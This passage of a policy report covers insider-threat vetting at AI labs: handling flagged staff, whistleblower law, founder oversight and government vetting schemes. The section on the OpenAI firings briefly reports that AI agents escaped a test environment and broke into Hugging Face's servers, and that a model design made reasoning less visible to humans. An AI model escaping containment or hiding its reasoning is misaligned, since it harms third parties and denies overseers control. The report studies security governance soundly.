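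Next, the lab asks about her contacts, using the same questions it asks everyone in the tier, including an American colleague with a flat in Shanghai. The visits to her parents are no reason to refuse her. The lab should ask her who invited her to give the lecture, what she talked about and whether the start-up has been in touch since. If her slides contain only published research and she agrees to clear future paid work with the lab, the lab should give her access under the usual two-person rule. If she had hidden that the start-up was still paying her a salary, the lab could turn her down, as it would anyone else.

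If an order like the June letter arrived after she started, the lab would have to cut off her access the same day. It should keep paying her and find her other work, since the order would concern her access, not her employment.

**London.** The lab can lawfully ask the same questions if they meet the data protection tests, and the same answers should lead to the same decision. But if the lab needed a US licence to show Yan something and the bureau refused it, American law would require the lab to treat her worse than a British colleague because of her nationality. The Equality Act has no general exception for employers who obey a foreign government. The lab could argue that it was safeguarding national security, but it might lose. If she had permanent residence in Britain, the EAR would treat her as British and the conflict would probably disappear. An order as broad as the June letter would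 have shut out her British colleagues as well.

In Paris, Yan would be in much the same position, although her claim would rest mainly on French law. The lab should keep her answers about relatives and travel separate from any note of her ethnic origin, which the GDPR protects as sensitive data.

The lab can avoid most of these conflicts by keeping its weights at one site in the United States. The cost of staffing secure rooms is already a reason to do this. Engineers in London and Paris could then work on products, published research and models that need no licence. The lab would have to apply that limit to everyone in those offices, including Americans, or it would again be sorting staff by nationality.

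## Acting on a concern and hearing the employee

Most people whom vetting flags have done nothing wrong, but a lab usually can't tell on the first day which ones are innocent. It needs a response that protects the weights immediately and does an innocent employee little lasting harm. Usually the best response is to pause the person's access and keep paying them while the lab investigates.

Suppose Marcus, an engineer in San Francisco, can loosen the transfer limits on the example lab's weights. A repeat credit check shows two loans totalling $46,000 that are more than 120 days overdue. Two days later, a colleague tells the security team that a consultancy in Dubai has offered Marcus $20,000 for advice on how AI companies organise their servers. The lab asks staff to report such offers, but Marcus hasn't reported this one.

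### The first week

An investigator first checks that the debts belong to Marcus by comparing his birth date and address, and asks the colleague exactly what he heard and when.

At the base rate assumed earlier, and with only the credit flag as evidence, the chance that Marcus is an insider is about 1.6%. His undeclared foreign offer raises it to about 14%, if such offers are ten times as common among insiders as among honest staff. A 14% chance is high enough to justify temporarily keeping him away from the weights, but far too low to justify dismissing him.

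The lab should pause the employee's access before anyone questions him, because a guilty employee who learns of the investigation may copy whatever he can still reach. If each of the roughly ten flags a year in the weights tier led to a two-week pause, the lab would lose about 20 weeks of work a year, or 0.2% of the tier's total.

A lawyer should approve the pause, because a pause based on the credit check might require advance notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The lab can avoid that question by basing the pause only on the colleague's account of the offer.

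The investigator then searches the logs of everything Marcus has done with the weights since he first got access. Google searched Linwei Ding's activity too late. If 95% of honest staff have clean logs but only 30% of thieves do, a clean log lowers the chance that Marcus is a thief from 14% to about 5%.

Someone from the personnel department handles Marcus's debts separately, as a welfare problem, and can offer him a debt counsellor or an advance on his salary. What he tells the counsellor should stay out of the security file unless he mentions an approach or a threat. Otherwise, fear of losing his job could push him towards selling secrets, as it did Thomas Cavanagh.

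### The interview, the decision and the appeal

The interviewer should begin with an open question, such as whether anyone outside has offered Marcus work lately, so that he can volunteer the answer. The lab should tell him what the concern is, that his pay will continue, and when to expect a decision. It can withhold the colleague's name and the details of its monitoring.

| What the lab finds | Reasonable response |
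|---|---|
| The debts belong to someone else, and he ignored the offer | Restore access the same day and correct the file |
| The debts are real, and he talked to the consultancy but gave it nothing | Restore access with conditions; help with the debts |
| He took money for harmless advice and hid it | Move him to work without access to weights; consider discipline |
| He described the lab's security or copied files | Preserve the evidence, dismiss him and contact the authorities |

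Decisions about access need a different standard of proof from decisions about employment. When the lab decides whether Marcus may access the weights, it can count doubt against him, as the clearance system does, because the lab can give him other work. To dismiss him, it should have evidence that he broke a rule.

Suppose Marcus shows the investigator his emails. He had one call with the consultancy, received no money and was too embarrassed about his debts to mention it. The heads of security and personnel restore his access after three weeks, but for six months a second person must approve any change he makes to the limits. They also give him a formal warning for not reporting the offer.

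Marcus appeals to an employment lawyer whom the lab pays a fixed fee to hear such cases. The lawyer took no part in the investigation, and can see the whole file and overturn the decision. She finds that the lab's policy told staff to report "paid work", which an engineer could read as excluding an offer he hadn't accepted. She cancels the warning but keeps the six-month condition, and the lab rewrites the policy.

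California law would not have required any of this, since a private employer there can generally dismiss people without a hearing or a reason. In London, Marcus could bring a colleague or union representative to a disciplinary hearing, and a tribunal could increase his compensation by up to 25% if the lab unreasonably refused him an appeal. In Paris, the lab would have to invite him to a meeting, with at least five working days' notice, before dismissing him, though it could suspend him in the meantime if it suspected serious misconduct.

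Wherever the employee works, the lab should record why it acted, what facts it relied on, what milder measures it considered and who made the decision. Without this record, nobody can later check whether the lab treated two engineers with similar debts the same way.

### Staff who are leaving

Marcus might resign anyway, perhaps because he resents the investigation. CERT, Carnegie Mellon's research centre on insider threats, reported in 2011 that many insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. Xuechen Li's alleged theft from xAI fits that pattern.

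A lab should therefore review a departing employee's activity before their last day. For the weight store, the review should cover the person's whole period of access, because a review of only the final month would miss most of a theft as slow as Ding's. If 20 people leave the weights tier each year and each review takes two days, the reviews would take an investigator 40 days a year.

The lab should also withdraw access to weights as soon as someone resigns, not at the end of their notice period. They can hand over their work through a colleague. If the lab dismisses someone, it should cut off their access during the dismissal meeting.

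Closing an administrator's account doesn't remove all of their access. They may know shared passwords, hold cryptographic keys or have set up automatic jobs that keep running under another account. The lab has to change the passwords and keys and find a new owner for each job. It should do the same when someone moves to another team.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A company can use a leak investigation to get rid of critics, and staff may suspect this even when it isn't true. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026 raised that suspicion.

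In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni worked on the company's investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

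Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting on the leak inquiry. The inquiry began after a September article about OpenAI's Astra model, which reportedly had a design that improved performance but made its reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly in disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

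OpenAI said its investigation found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It later described a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had disclosed, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI has not published the specific violations.

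The researchers describe three different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says she had been given access to it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but nobody did. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the researchers' letter, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it outside the company.

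The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other outside groups.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. An AI company must be able to dismiss people who give away its designs, and disappearing messages make a leak hard to prove or disprove. But the researchers' jobs gave them legitimate reasons to talk to people outside the company. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR, which conflicts with what Korbak says he heard. Written reasons for the dismissals would have settled that point, and an independent reviewer could have checked whether Wang asked IT to remove her access.

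OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before, after a hacker broke into its internal staff forum in early 2023 and stole details of its technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an employee, then warned the board in a memo that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign theft, according to Huxiu. Aschenbrenner said HR gave him a warning for sending the memo, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

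A lab can reduce such disputes by agreeing in writing, before an audit starts, what its staff may tell the auditors. Someone outside the management chain should approve any investigation of an employee who has criticised the company's safety or security. The approver should ask which rule the employee broke and what happened to others who broke it.

### What whistleblower law protects

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for better whistleblower protection, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. California responded the next year with SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026. Europe relies mainly on general whistleblower laws.

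| | California's SB 53 | EU directive of 2019 | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Mainly employees who assess or manage the gravest risks | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Employees and most other workers, including agency staff |
| What they can report | A serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, and cover-ups |
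| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate | An internal channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases | The employer, a lawyer or a listed regulator; others under stricter conditions |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can report a breach of the law itself, but only "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no breach. These are staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, which include a theft of weights that causes death, injury or property damage, according to Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation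 Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*. A custodian of weights therefore has a good claim to be covered, but a product engineer may not.

Legislators removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A contractor who maintains the weight servers and sees staff bypass the two-person rule would need to rely on other laws for protection. The lab can partly close this gap by promising contractors the same protection in their contracts.

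Lawyers disagree about what a wronged employee can win. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists damages, a court order and legal fees, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for leaving out compensatory and punitive damages. The rules on proof favour employees more clearly. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This will be much easier if the company recorded its reasons at the time.

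SB 53 would probably not have protected the OpenAI researchers' conversations with outsiders, because the list of recipients in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* does not include independent evaluators or journalists. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for warnings they gave their own managers.

The EU directive lets people go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent, and it can protect someone who reveals a trade secret to expose a breach. It doesn't excuse a separate crime committed to get the evidence, and UK law doesn't protect a disclosure that is itself a crime. An employee should therefore not copy the weights to prove that they are badly guarded.

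These laws also affect how a lab monitors its staff. An employee preparing to report a concern may read files outside her usual work and save a few of them, much as a thief would. If an investigator finds that this explains an alert, he should hand the case to a lawyer outside the security team. SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, and investigators should never use the logs to identify who used it.

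### Who checks the founders

Founders never applied for their jobs, so nobody screened them, and they can usually dismiss the head of security. Huxiu quotes a recruiter of security staff saying that security teams have no veto and executives do what they want. A former security chief at ASML, which makes chip-making machines, estimated that 90% of companies ignore the risk of someone infiltrating their leadership.

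Companies spend more readily on executives' physical safety. Nvidia spent nearly $4 million protecting its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in its 2026 financial year. Bodyguards are little help if the threat is a new friend or investor whom the executive trusts.

The US government requires the most senior manager of a defence contractor to hold a clearance before the company can do classified work. At an AI lab, the independent directors could hire an outside firm to vet the founders and senior executives, using the same questions as for the weights tier. The firm would report its results to the directors. The head of security should be able to refuse an executive access and take any dispute to the directors. The chief executive should need the directors' consent to dismiss the head of security.

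Some companies already have former intelligence officials as directors or advisers. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024, and Anthropic appointed a former deputy director of the CIA to its national security advisory council in 2025. A board can overrule a chief executive, but an advisory council normally can't.

Even a board has little power over a founder who controls most of the votes and can replace the directors. In that case, the best protection is technical controls that deny the founder access to the weights and apply the two-person rule to his requests without exception.

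### Signs that a programme is failing

If reviewers never uphold an appeal, they may be approving whatever the investigators decide, but a few failed appeals are weak evidence of this. Even if one decision in ten is wrong and the reviewers catch every mistake, there is a 28% chance that 12 appeals in a row will fail. The chance that 30 in a row will fail is about 4%, so after 30 failed appeals the directors should have an outsider reread the files.

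The weights tier should produce only about ten alerts a year, so if one goes unreviewed for more than a week, the lab has too few investigators or isn't taking the programme seriously.

A fall in self-reporting is more worrying. The lab can detect it by comparing its credit alerts with what staff had already reported. If employees reported six of last year's nine overdue debts themselves but only one of this year's nine, they have probably stopped trusting the security team. The directors should then ask what happened to the people who reported something last year.

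The lab should also check whether it investigates employees who raise safety concerns more often than their colleagues. Suppose 20 of the 200 people in the weights tier have formally raised safety concerns, and five of the year's ten investigations are about them. Five or more would happen by chance less than 1 time in 500. There may be an innocent explanation, since safety researchers often talk to outsiders as part of their work, but someone other than the head of security should check.

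## What governments can do that companies cannot

No private employer can look up an applicant in a counterintelligence service's files. This is a serious gap if the attacker is a leading state, because its agents can have genuine degrees, clean records and finances in order. Thiergart and colleagues call the five sensitivity levels in their SL5 draft the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they describe private vetting as "inherently limited". Their first open question is whether it could ever be enough. They assume an attacker that can put the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion into one operation.

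They suggest that companies may need government help, through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers.

### What secret files and warnings would add

A search of FBI and intelligence files would probably miss most insiders, but it would flag few innocent people. Governments don't publish the error rates of these searches, but suppose one identifies one insider in five and wrongly flags one innocent person in 2,000. If 4 of the example lab's 4,000 staff are insiders, the search would flag an average of 0.8 insiders and 2 innocent people. About 29% of its flags would be correct, compared with 1.6% for the yearly check in the earlier example.

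The other 3.2 insiders would pass government vetting. An intelligence service can choose agents unknown to the other side. About two-thirds of the Americans in the Pentagon's espionage study held a clearance when they began to spy. So government vetting would not be enough against a leading state either, and the lab would still need two-person approval and limits on transfers.

Besides vetting staff, governments can warn labs about specific threats. Suppose a Dubai consultancy approaches an engineer with overdue loans, and an agency knows that the consultancy is a front for a foreign service. The agency could tell the lab, which would not learn this from years of credit checks. Someone at the lab needs a clearance to receive a secret warning, but clearing five people on the security team may be enough. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes faster clearances for key industry staff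 for this purpose, and a clear procedure for employees who want to report threats to the government. The Department of Homeland Security already sponsors clearances for some people at critical infrastructure companies that have no classified contract.

### Why a lab can't simply request clearances

To get clearances for everyone else, a company normally needs a sponsor and a classified contract, and weights it trained with its own money are not normally classified. A lab that works for the Pentagon may have such a contract, but it can request clearances only for staff who need access to classified information for that work. If 15 of the 200 people in the example lab's weights tier work on the contract, the other 185 can reach the same weights without a clearance.

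Congress could make model weights secret by law. The Atomic Energy Act already does this for nuclear weapon designs from the moment someone produces them, even if that person has never worked for the government. But companies run commercial models in ordinary data centres, often in several countries. Congress would have to stop that business or exempt so many copies that the law protected little. Classification would also shut out nearly all non-citizens. It would make more sense for a model that a lab never releases and uses only for its own research.

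### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026, a week before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the military and intelligence agencies' use of AI, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). It also ordered the heads of the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the intelligence community to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI, and gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to do so.

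"Assisting with personnel vetting" is one of six things the partnerships "may include", so the agencies could meet the deadline without vetting anybody. The memorandum leaves open who would investigate, what the employer would learn and how a rejected engineer could appeal. It also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government.

No agency appears to have announced a vetting partnership since then, but the memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, so agencies may have made undisclosed arrangements. On 20 October, NSA (2026) and other agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intentions, but these cover the behaviour of software, not employees. The measures Constantin described in late November, such as hiring investigators from US intelligence, were the companies' own.

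The NSA is considering whether to require US clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and to see significant findings first, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources. The agency is alarmed by how good AI models have become at finding weaknesses in encryption. It has shown its proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the NSA's request.

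These rules would protect discoveries about encryption, not model weights, but they would set a precedent for requiring clearances from people who work on a private company's own research. The government has rarely done this in theoretical science.

Congress has focused on guidance and audits. ClearanceJobs reports that a provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act, Congress's regular legislation on the intelligence agencies, calls for an "AI Security Playbook" covering model weights, insider threats and clearance decisions. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the NSA write a security playbook, according to ExecutiveGov.

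Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed independent audits of large AI developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Their bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a House AI bill would also have Congress's audit office examine how companies protect weights. An audit could show whether a lab vets its staff carefully, but it wouldn't give the lab access to government files.

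### Four ways to involve the government

The US government already vets private employees outside the clearance system. It checks scientists who handle dangerous pathogens, and it requires nuclear plants to run their own vetting programmes. The table compares these schemes with clearances and with one possible version of a new law for AI staff.

| Design | Who investigates | Who decides | What the employer learns | How a person appeals |
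|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance through a classified contract | Usually the Pentagon's vetting agency | Usually the same agency | Whether the person is eligible | In writing, and usually at a hearing before an administrative judge |
| Government check, as for dangerous pathogens | The FBI | The health or agriculture department | Whether the person may have access | In writing to the department, then in court |
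| Licensed employer programme, as at nuclear plants | The plant operator, with criminal records from the FBI | The operator | Nearly everything it needs for the decision | To managers independent of the decision |
| New law for AI staff | An agency searches government files; the lab does the rest | The lab, unless the agency objects | The agency's answer, with a summary where possible | To an independent panel that can see the secret evidence |

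The FBI checks everyone who wants access to the pathogens that US law calls select agents, such as anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus. It compares their fingerprints and personal details with government records. The legal grounds for refusal include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use and a past commitment to a mental institution. The government may also refuse someone whom it reasonably suspects of acting for a foreign power. Approval lasts up to three years.

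A lab might prefer this scheme to clearances because it doesn't require citizenship. It does exclude people on temporary visas from countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea, but China is not on that list. So Yan, the Chinese engineer in the earlier example, could pass, and nobody would ask about her weekly calls to her parents or her debts.

A fixed list can miss a troubled insider with a clean record. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He kept his access to anthrax for most of the next seven years and died in 2008 before a trial. Since 2012, federal rules have also required laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens to assess their own staff before giving them access and to monitor them for problems afterwards.

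At nuclear plants, the employer does most of the vetting. Before letting someone enter protected areas without an escort, the operator must verify the person's identity and past jobs, check their credit, ask others about their character, arrange a psychological assessment and test for drugs and alcohol. Supervisors learn to recognise worrying behaviour. The operator repeats criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for some critical jobs.

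A lab could take many of these measures today, but it would have to justify them under ordinary employment law, whereas a nuclear plant operator can point to a federal regulation that requires them. Nevo cites the nuclear regulator as a precedent for relaxing employment law for AI staff, and wants two federal agencies, CISA and the Pentagon's vetting agency, to design the screening.

Plant operators also share information about people they have refused, so someone turned down by one plant for lying can't quietly get a job at another. AI companies would find this useful, since a lab that dismisses an engineer for copying files may be reluctant to tell a rival why. But a mistake in the shared records would then hurt an innocent person's chances across the whole industry, and frontier AI has far fewer employers than most industries. The operators do not search counterintelligence files themselves,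 so a programme like theirs would do little to catch an agent with a clean background.

A new law could combine the best features of the two schemes. The lab could interview its staff, check their work history and monitor its systems under rules, and a regulator would inspect its compliance. An agency would search FBI and intelligence service files for records on the few people who can copy weights or loosen the limits on them. It could send the lab a recommendation without revealing its sources, as Just Security proposes. At the example lab, the access review described earlier would shrink the group needing these searches to 70 people, so the agency would need very few staff to do them.

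Such a law would also settle the programme's status under Title VII, whose national security exception doesn't cover a lab's voluntary policy. Congress would have to specify separately which state privacy rules the law overrides. A broad exemption would be a mistake, because a secret file search doesn't require a lab to hide an ordinary credit report from the person it concerns.

Nevo goes further and proposes highly secure data centres that the government would own and run with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories. Only vetted people essential to the operation could enter. That would give the government a clear basis for vetting, but it would cost tens of billions of dollars and put a company's most valuable property in a government building.

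### State vetting in Europe

A new US law would do little to help the example lab vet staff in its London and Paris offices. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for foreign staff and offices as another open question. Several European governments already vet private employees, though mostly in industries chosen before model weights became a security concern.

| Country | Who can request a state check | What the employer learns | Could an AI lab use it? |
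|---|---|---|---|
| UK | A government department or an approved contractor | Whether the person has clearance | With a government sponsor |
| France | Operators of vital sites, and organisations with protected research zones | The authorities' opinion | Perhaps, through a protected zone |
| Finland | Public and private employers with qualifying jobs | Findings relevant to the job | Probably, if the harm from a theft would be great enough |
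| Germany | Companies with classified work or listed sensitive sites | Only whether the person may do the job | Not for weights alone |
| Netherlands | Employers with posts that a minister has designated | Whether the person receives a certificate | Only if a minister designates the posts |

British vetting has several levels. The baseline check, which employers can carry out themselves, covers identity, the right to work, recent jobs and unspent convictions. A Counter-Terrorist Check adds a search of the security service's records. A Security Check, required for regular access to Secret material, also covers credit history. Developed Vetting, for regular access to Top Secret material, adds a long interview, a close look at the person's finances and enquiries with people who know them.

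Britain has no general citizenship rule for these clearances, although officials usually expect five years' residence for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. A French researcher who has lived in London for six years could therefore qualify for a Security Check, but neither she nor the lab can apply without a sponsor. An employee or contractor who loses clearance can appeal within the organisation and then to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, but a job applicant can't use the panel.

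Since 2012, companies in France have been able to ask the government to create a "restricted-regime zone" around research that could strengthen a foreign military, spread weapons or harm the French economy. The head of the site then needs a favourable opinion from the responsible ministry before letting anyone work there. Entering without permission is a crime punishable by up to six months in prison. The scheme covers know-how as well as classified work, so it suits an AI lab better than the clearance system does. The example lab would still have to persuade a ministry that its Paris office qualified.

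In Finland, a private employer can ask Supo, the security and intelligence service, to check a person who agrees in writing. The Security Clearance Act of 2014 covers jobs in which someone could endanger national security or damage an extremely important private economic interest. A company whose weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would have a strong case that it has such an interest. Supo tells the employer what it considers relevant, and the employer makes the decision. The employer gets more information than it would under the American clearance system, and is responsible for using it fairly.

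German companies can obtain state checks for staff who could sabotage vital facilities, such as parts of the telephone network. These checks are meant to prevent sabotage rather than theft of a model, and AI labs are not on the list of vital facilities. The Dutch law on positions of trust can cover jobs at private companies, but only those that a minister has selected. In April 2025 the Dutch government also published a draft law to screen people who want access to sensitive knowledge at universities and research institutes, but this would not help a commercial lab.

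The EU has a common scheme too. Its 2022 directive on critical entities requires governments to let companies that run essential services, such as power grids and hospitals, request background checks on people in sensitive roles. The minimum check covers identity and relevant criminal records. The directive does not list AI development among its sectors. It does list digital infrastructure, which includes data centres, but exempts that sector from the article on background checks. National governments may go further.

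### Errors that nobody can challenge

The most serious objection to using secret files is that an innocent person may never learn what is in them. Torsten Leander, a Swedish carpenter, began temporary work in 1979 at a naval museum next to a naval base. He lost the job after a security check, and the authorities refused to tell him what the police files contained.

In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the European Court of Human Rights found that Sweden had interfered with Leander's private life but that national security justified it. The court relied on Sweden's safeguards, including the presence of members of parliament on the board that approved the release of police information. Three of the seven judges thought Leander lacked an effective way to challenge the decision.

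Leander saw his file in 1997, after 18 years. It was mainly about lawful political and union activities. The government admitted that he had never been a security risk and paid him 400,000 kronor. Claire, the Paris applicant who marched against frontier AI, could be in a similar position if a police force had recorded the march and a ministry advised the lab against hiring her.

At the rates assumed above, a search of files on the 200 people in the weights tier would wrongly flag 0.1 people on average. Even if each yearly search made new mistakes, the lab would see only about one every ten years. But those mistakes would be unusually hard to correct. The lab would know only that the government had objected, so it couldn't ask the employee about the record, and she is often the only person who could explain an error such as an address that belonged to her cousin.

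Governments can give people a hearing without disclosing all the evidence. Under German law, the authorities must normally let a person respond before refusing them clearance, and a lawyer may attend. British courts sometimes appoint a special advocate, who can see the secret evidence and argue for the employee but can't discuss that evidence with them. In *Regner v. Czech Republic* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the withdrawal of an official's clearance on secret grounds, partly because Czech judges had read the file. Under the *Egan* decision, American courts usually can't review the merits of a clearance decision. A law for AI staff should therefore expressly allow judges to review the evidence.

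### Delay and lost recruits

The SL5 task force wants labs to be able to reach its standard within six months of deciding to do so. A contractor's first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average, or about eight months. A lab that started vetting only when it needed the protection would miss the target by about two months on that step alone, so labs would have to start while the threat still looked distant.

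A search of existing files should be much quicker than a full clearance, because nobody has to visit former neighbours. The time lost also depends on what staff may do while they wait. Under the example lab's rules, newcomers start as model users after two weeks, but the cryptography researchers have no such arrangement. Geo News quotes an estimate that the pause has already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones.

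Some good candidates will withdraw. At one US agency, about 10% do. At that rate, the example lab would lose four of the 40 people who join its weights tier each year. The loss would be larger if the government accepted only citizens. One of Reuters' sources warned that some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. Companies would have to ask for exemptions or give the research to Americans.

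Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's plan would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. His argument is strong for theorems, which anyone can rediscover, but weaker for model weights. A rival that can't steal a model has to pay for its own training run, so preventing the theft can delay the rival even if the methods are widely known.

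### Power over a company's staff

A government that decides who may work on a model can also use that power against the company developing it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had defended the security of the 2020 election. The order also suspended clearances held by people at Krebs's employer, the security company SentinelOne. Fewer than ten of its employees had one, so the company could keep operating. If a lab's 70 weight custodians all needed clearances, a similar order might force it to stop training.

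A lab that used classified contracts to get its staff vetted would be especially vulnerable in a dispute over military use of its model, because it could lose the vetted people who guard the model. The White House memorandum orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Staff who no longer need classified information for a contract lose their access and can't appeal.

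Congress might also find it harder to investigate. According to Crowell & Moring, an executive order of 20 November 2026 requires federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks about their dealings with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A lab that believed officials were rejecting its engineers for political reasons might be unable to give Congress the letters proving it.

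The pathogen rules are safer in this respect because they base most refusals on listed facts about one person. A law for AI staff could do the same, and forbid officials from considering the employer's politics, contracts or public criticism of the government. Approvals should last for a fixed term, even if a contract ends sooner. If an agency objected to several people at one lab within a short time, the appeals panel should examine those cases together, because an unreasonable pattern may not be apparent from a single refusal.
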